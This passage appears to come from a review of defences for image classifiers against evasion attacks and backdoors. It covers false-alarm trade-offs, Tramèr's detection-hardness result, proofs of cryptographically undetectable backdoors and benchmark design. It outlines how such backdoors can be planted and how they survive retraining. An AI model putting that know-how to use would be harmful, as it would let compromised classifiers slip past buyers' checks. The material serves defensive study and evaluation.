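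| Activation detectors such as TED and UniGuard | No | No | Yes | Yes | Trainer, buyer |
| Score comparisons such as feature squeezing and STRIP | No | No | No | Yes | Trainer, buyer, and API users who receive scores |
| Purification and redrawing | No | No | No | No, but they need a generative model | All three |

No defence that everyone can use has yet been shown to work against both attacks. DiffPure left a solid patch in place, and Chang and colleagues did not test redrawing against an attacker who knew about it.

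Real defenders often do not fit neatly into one of these roles. Abad and colleagues point out that a developer who retrains a downloaded network cannot filter the data used to train the original, and a customer who sends data to a closed training service cannot inspect the resulting network. Of the backdoor defences they reviewed, nearly 60% act after training and 33% during it, while fewer than 1% cover every stage. Many defences also assume that the defender has clean images from the original training set. Abad and colleagues consider this unrealistic for publicly shared models and recommend using similar images from other sources.

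The two attacks also require different work from defenders at different stages. In the overview by Wu and colleagues, defenders who act before training clean the data to stop backdoors, but choose a sturdier network design to resist evasion. For a finished network, the overview lists only backdoor defences. The two kinds of defence start from the same materials only during training and at the time of use, so a joint defence fits most naturally at those stages. PUD is an exception because it starts from a finished network.

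### False alarms

Suppose a classifier receives 1,000,000 images, of which 100 are malicious. A detector that catches 97% of attacks and wrongly rejects 1% of ordinary images raises 97 true alarms and 9,999 false ones.

False alarm rates seem to favour a single detector. If a defender runs two specialist detectors, one for each attack, and rejects an image when either flags it, the pair will reject more ordinary images than either would alone. If each wrongly rejects 1% of ordinary images and their errors are independent, the pair rejects 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. The table compares this with two general detectors that each catch both attacks, where the defender rejects an image only if both flag it.

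| Arrangement | Attacks caught | Ordinary images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One general detector | 97 | 9,999 |
| Two specialists, either can reject | 97 | 19,898 |
| Two general detectors, both must agree | 94 | 100 |

Requiring two detectors to agree removes nearly all the false alarms, but this does not work with detectors that each catch only one kind of attack, because each misses the attack the other catches. A detector that catches both attacks may therefore be most valuable as one of a pair. The figure of 100 assumes that the two detectors' errors are independent, but detectors that read the same activations would probably make errors on the same muddy or badly lit signs.

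The general detector's advantage over two specialists is also smaller than it appears in the table. A defender can set each specialist's false rejection rate to 0.5%, which brings the total back to about 1%. Each specialist then misses more attacks, and how many more depends on the detector. Finding out whether one general detector is better than two specialists requires testing them at the same total false rejection rate.

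A detector that catches 97 of the 100 attacks needs a false rejection rate of about 0.01% for half of its alarms to be real. That is a hundredth of UniGuard's lowest preset. Such a low rate is also hard to verify. A defender who saw no false alarms among 30,000 clean images could be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.01%, but 1,000 clean images would be far too few.

The harm a false alarm does depends on how the system has to respond. A website can ask the user to upload another photograph. A car camera that classified 30 frames a second would raise 18 false alarms a minute at a 1% false-alarm rate, and the car cannot stop for each one.

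### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) shows how to turn any robust detector into a classifier that withstands changes half as large as those the detector can handle.

Take a photograph of a stop sign and a detector that protects it up to a budget of 8/255. The detector accepts the original and labels it correctly. It also either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within the budget. Now an attacker changes the photograph by up to 4/255. Tramèr's classifier handles the altered image in two steps:

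1. Run the detector. If it accepts the image, return its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search every image within 4/255 of the altered one until the detector accepts one, and return the label of that image.

The search must succeed, because the detector accepts the original stop sign, which lies within 4/255 of the altered image. The search may find another accepted image first. That image is at most 4/255 from the altered one, which is at most 4/255 from the original, so it lies within the 8/255 that the detector protects, and its label must be "stop sign". Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

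The proof also works in reverse. A defender can turn a classifier that resists changes of 4/255 into a detector for changes of 8/255 by rejecting any image if the classifier gives a different label to another image within 4/255 of it. This detector also rejects some ordinary images, so its clean accuracy can be as low as the classifier's robust accuracy.

Neither construction is practical, because the search could cover too many images. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each value can change by up to 4 steps in either direction, it has as many as nine possible settings, and the search could cover about 10²⁹³¹ images. A fast detector could therefore exist even if no fast classifier did. Tramèr replies that extra computation at the time of use is not known to make classifiers much more robust, and that they seem mainly to lack data. His construction needs no more training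 data than the detector did, so an impressive detector would still imply that a surprisingly robust classifier could be built from the same data.

Tramèr used this to check the published claims for 14 detectors, adding up each detector's false rejection rate, its share of missed attacks and its classifier's ordinary error rate to get an upper limit on total failures. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. NIC's claimed protection of at least 96% of CIFAR-10 images at 4/255 implies a classifier with 96% robust accuracy at 2/255, when the best available reached 85%. The twelve also included feature squeezing and the local-dimension detector, both of which had already failed against stronger attacks.

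The same check applies to UniGuard, which caught at least 96% of adversarial examples with its false-alarm rate preset to 1%. If those rates held against every possible attack at 8/255, on a network that misclassifies 6% of ordinary images, then missed attacks, false alarms and misclassifications would total at most 4 + 1 + 6 = 11%. That would imply a classifier with at least 89% robust accuracy at 4/255, whereas the best classifier Tramèr could cite, trained without extra data, had about 79%. It is more likely that some untested attack would get past UniGuard than that it is that good, though it might be, and newer classifiers have narrowed the gap.

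The result means that designing a detector to catch backdoors as well does not make detecting evasion attacks any easier. It does not apply to the yellow square, because the proof needs a measure of size in which the combined effect of two successive changes is never larger than the sum of their sizes. The usual measure of a patch, the number of adjoining pixels it covers, does not meet this condition. Changing a picture with a sticker in one corner into one with a sticker in the opposite corner alters two separate areas, which do not form a single patch of twice the size.

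### Backdoors that no test can find

The theoretical obstacle is more severe for backdoors. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a malicious trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold. An efficient test is one whose computing time does not grow too steeply as the problem gets larger.

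Their first construction works on any classifier and relies on digital signatures. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored classifier treats part of the input as a possible signature for the rest. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer the attacker chose, and otherwise it behaves normally. A tester who can only submit images would have to forge a signature to see any difference. Even someone who had collected many triggered images could not make a new one. But a buyer who examined the network's structure might notice the part that checks signatures.

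The second construction hides the backdoor even from a defender who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to simple networks with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed during training. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure but draws those weights from a subtly different source. Telling the two sources apart would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is too hard even for quantum computers. If they are right, no efficient method, including spectral signatures, can detect the backdoor. The trigger is less secure than in the first construction because it is one fixed change that anyone who sees it can copy.

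These backdoors also undermine tests for evasion. Suppose a training method produced only classifiers with no adversarial examples. A malicious trainer could still deliver a backdoored classifier that no efficient test can distinguish from an honest one, even though the holder of the key can find an adversarial example near every image. A buyer therefore cannot certify that a finished network is robust just by examining or attacking it.

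Randomized smoothing is consistent with this, because its certificate applies to the majority vote over noisy copies, not to the original network. Goldwasser and colleagues propose a similar averaging method, which removes the effect of any sufficiently small change. But the defender has to know how large the trigger might be, and a trainer who knows how much noise the defender will add can prepare a larger trigger.

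Retraining is not guaranteed to remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer can rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers but ordinary gradient training no longer changes it. A buyer would presumably notice that training had no effect, but the backdoor would remain.

### How far the proofs are from practice

The 2022 proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the attacker controls training, so they do not cover someone who can only add images, such as stop signs with stickers, to a dataset. The researchers expect that poisoned data would usually leave detectable traces. The stronger proof also covers only networks much simpler than modern image classifiers.

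Researchers have since extended the theory to more realistic networks. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) construct a backdoor for deep networks that even unlimited computing power would barely help a defender detect from the weights. The construction requires the first layer to be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences between inputs too much. The backdoor lets the attacker find very different inputs that the network treats as almost the same, rather than similar images that it labels differently.

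Bogdanov and colleagues describe an earlier alternative, which hides a network's workings cryptographically, as far from practical. They also identify a weakness in one of the 2022 constructions, where someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples stronger than those the backdoor provides. This matters for ordinary image classifiers, which are already open to evasion. An undetectable backdoor gives an attacker the most extra power over a classifier that is otherwise robust.

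Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, claim the first proof of undetectability for the pre-trained image classifiers people actually use, including vision transformers. The proof compares the backdoored network with a clean one whose weights also contain added random noise, not with the original published network. A defender might therefore treat the noise itself as suspicious, but would then also reject harmless noisy networks.

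All these proofs are about examining the network. They do not show whether a triggered image would look unusual, so they do not rule out detectors that screen incoming images.

### Removing what nobody can detect

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to hand washing, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

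A program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs illustrates the idea. Suppose the user wants 27 + 15 and the program works with remainders after division by 100. The user picks a random number, say 40, and asks the program for 27 + 40 and 15 − 40. The correct answers are 67 and 75. The user then asks for their sum and gets 42, without ever having asked for 27 + 15. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time, so after many repetitions with different random numbers, the most common answer is almost certainly right.

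Randomized smoothing also queries the classifier many times and combines the answers, but it uses only images close to the incoming one. A malicious trainer can corrupt the classifier's answers on all of those images without noticeably lowering its overall accuracy. In the addition example, the queries are spread over the full range of ordinary inputs, and a program that passed an accuracy test must answer most of them correctly.

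Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such methods work when the correct answers are close to certain simple functions, including linear functions, polynomials and shallow decision trees. The defender only has to submit inputs and read the outputs, so even an API user could apply them. But they also showed that no such method can work for every kind of data. Their solutions don't cover image classification, where no known rule gives the label of one stop sign from the labels of random other photographs.

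Purification and redrawing follow the same strategy but lack the proof. They process every image the same way and don't depend on finding the backdoor, which is an advantage if some backdoors are undetectable. Experiments are still needed to determine whether they remove the trigger.

### What a fair joint test would contain

Testing a single defence requires the same four kinds of image as testing layered defences, and the tester should run them through both clean and backdoored networks.

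| Images | Clean network | Backdoored network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | False rejections and lost accuracy when there is no attack | The same, after any repair |
| Perturbed | Protection against evasion alone | Whether the backdoor weakens that protection |
| Triggered | Errors that the sticker causes by itself | Protection against the backdoor alone |
| Perturbed and triggered | A baseline for the combined change | Protection against attacks such as AdvTrojan |

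Abad and colleagues found that most papers on backdoor defences do not discuss how the defence affects a clean network.

Every attack should be tested on the same photographs. Suppose perturbations get past a defence on 10 of 100 stop signs, and a backdoor trigger gets past it on 8 others. Separate tests would give success rates of 10% and 8%, but an attacker who could choose the better method for each sign would succeed on 18. Tramèr recommends counting an image as protected only if the defence accepts and correctly labels the original, and rejects or correctly labels every altered version. A joint test could apply this rule to perturbations, triggers and combinations of the two.

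The tester should set one threshold using clean images, before running any attack, and keep it and other settings, such as the strength of a blur, the same for every result in the table. Otherwise the defence benefits from knowledge that a real defender lacks. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, recommend stating what each side knows so that readers can check for such hidden assumptions.

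Researchers disagree about how much a test should assume the attacker knows. Miller and colleagues think an attacker may well know everything about the classifier but is less likely to know the detector too. This may be true of a private system, but attackers would soon know a popular detector with public code. Researchers can report results both for attackers who know the detector and for attackers who don't. An attacker who knows it should be able to adapt the perturbation, the trigger and the balance between them to the complete defence, and to submit an image repeatedly if the defence is random. UniGuard's adaptive tests covered one backdoor method and one evasion method, separately.

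The attacks should also vary in strength. Miller and colleagues point out that a larger change may fool the classifier more often but be easier to detect, so the most dangerous attack may be a moderate one.

Average clean accuracy is not enough to evaluate a defence that repairs the network, because it can hide a large loss in one class. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair on CIFAR-100 that cut a backdoor's success rate to 0.05% and raised average clean accuracy by 0.72 percentage points. But in each of three repetitions, the worst-affected class lost between 24 and 26 points. With 100 equally large classes, a 25-point loss in one class lowers the average by only 0.25 points, which gains in other classes can offset. A repaired traffic-sign classifier could therefore have higher average accuracy but fail to recognise an additional 25%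 of all stop signs.

A low attack success rate after a repair can also be misleading. Song and colleagues cite studies in which suppressed backdoors quickly recovered or could be reactivated. A test should therefore check whether the backdoor returns, for instance by training the repaired network a little further and trying the trigger again.

Finally, the natural baseline for a joint defence is a good evasion defence and a good backdoor defence running together. For a fair comparison, the pair should have the same access and the same total false rejection rate as the joint defence.

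Such a test would require a lot of computation. Abad and colleagues' experiments covered only backdoors and still took more than 170 days of computing. Adapting a backdoor usually requires training the network again, whereas a perturbation can be adapted by running another search on the trained network.

### Do current benchmarks do this?

No benchmark from 2025 or 2026 appears to contain all of these tests. RobustBench measures evasion on classifiers whose training was not poisoned. BackdoorBench covers many backdoors and repairs, but its "robust accuracy" is accuracy on triggered images, not under evasion attacks. Abad and colleagues' comparison also omits evasion.

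Benchmark coverage is incomplete even for backdoors alone. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that most benchmarks focus on poisoned data and altered weights and rarely include backdoors hidden in a network's structure. One exception is a round of TrojAI, a public backdoor-detection benchmark, that included networks with hidden branches.

Fu and colleagues' tests of UniGuard fill in much of the table but leave out images with both changes, which Chang and colleagues included in their small test of redrawing.
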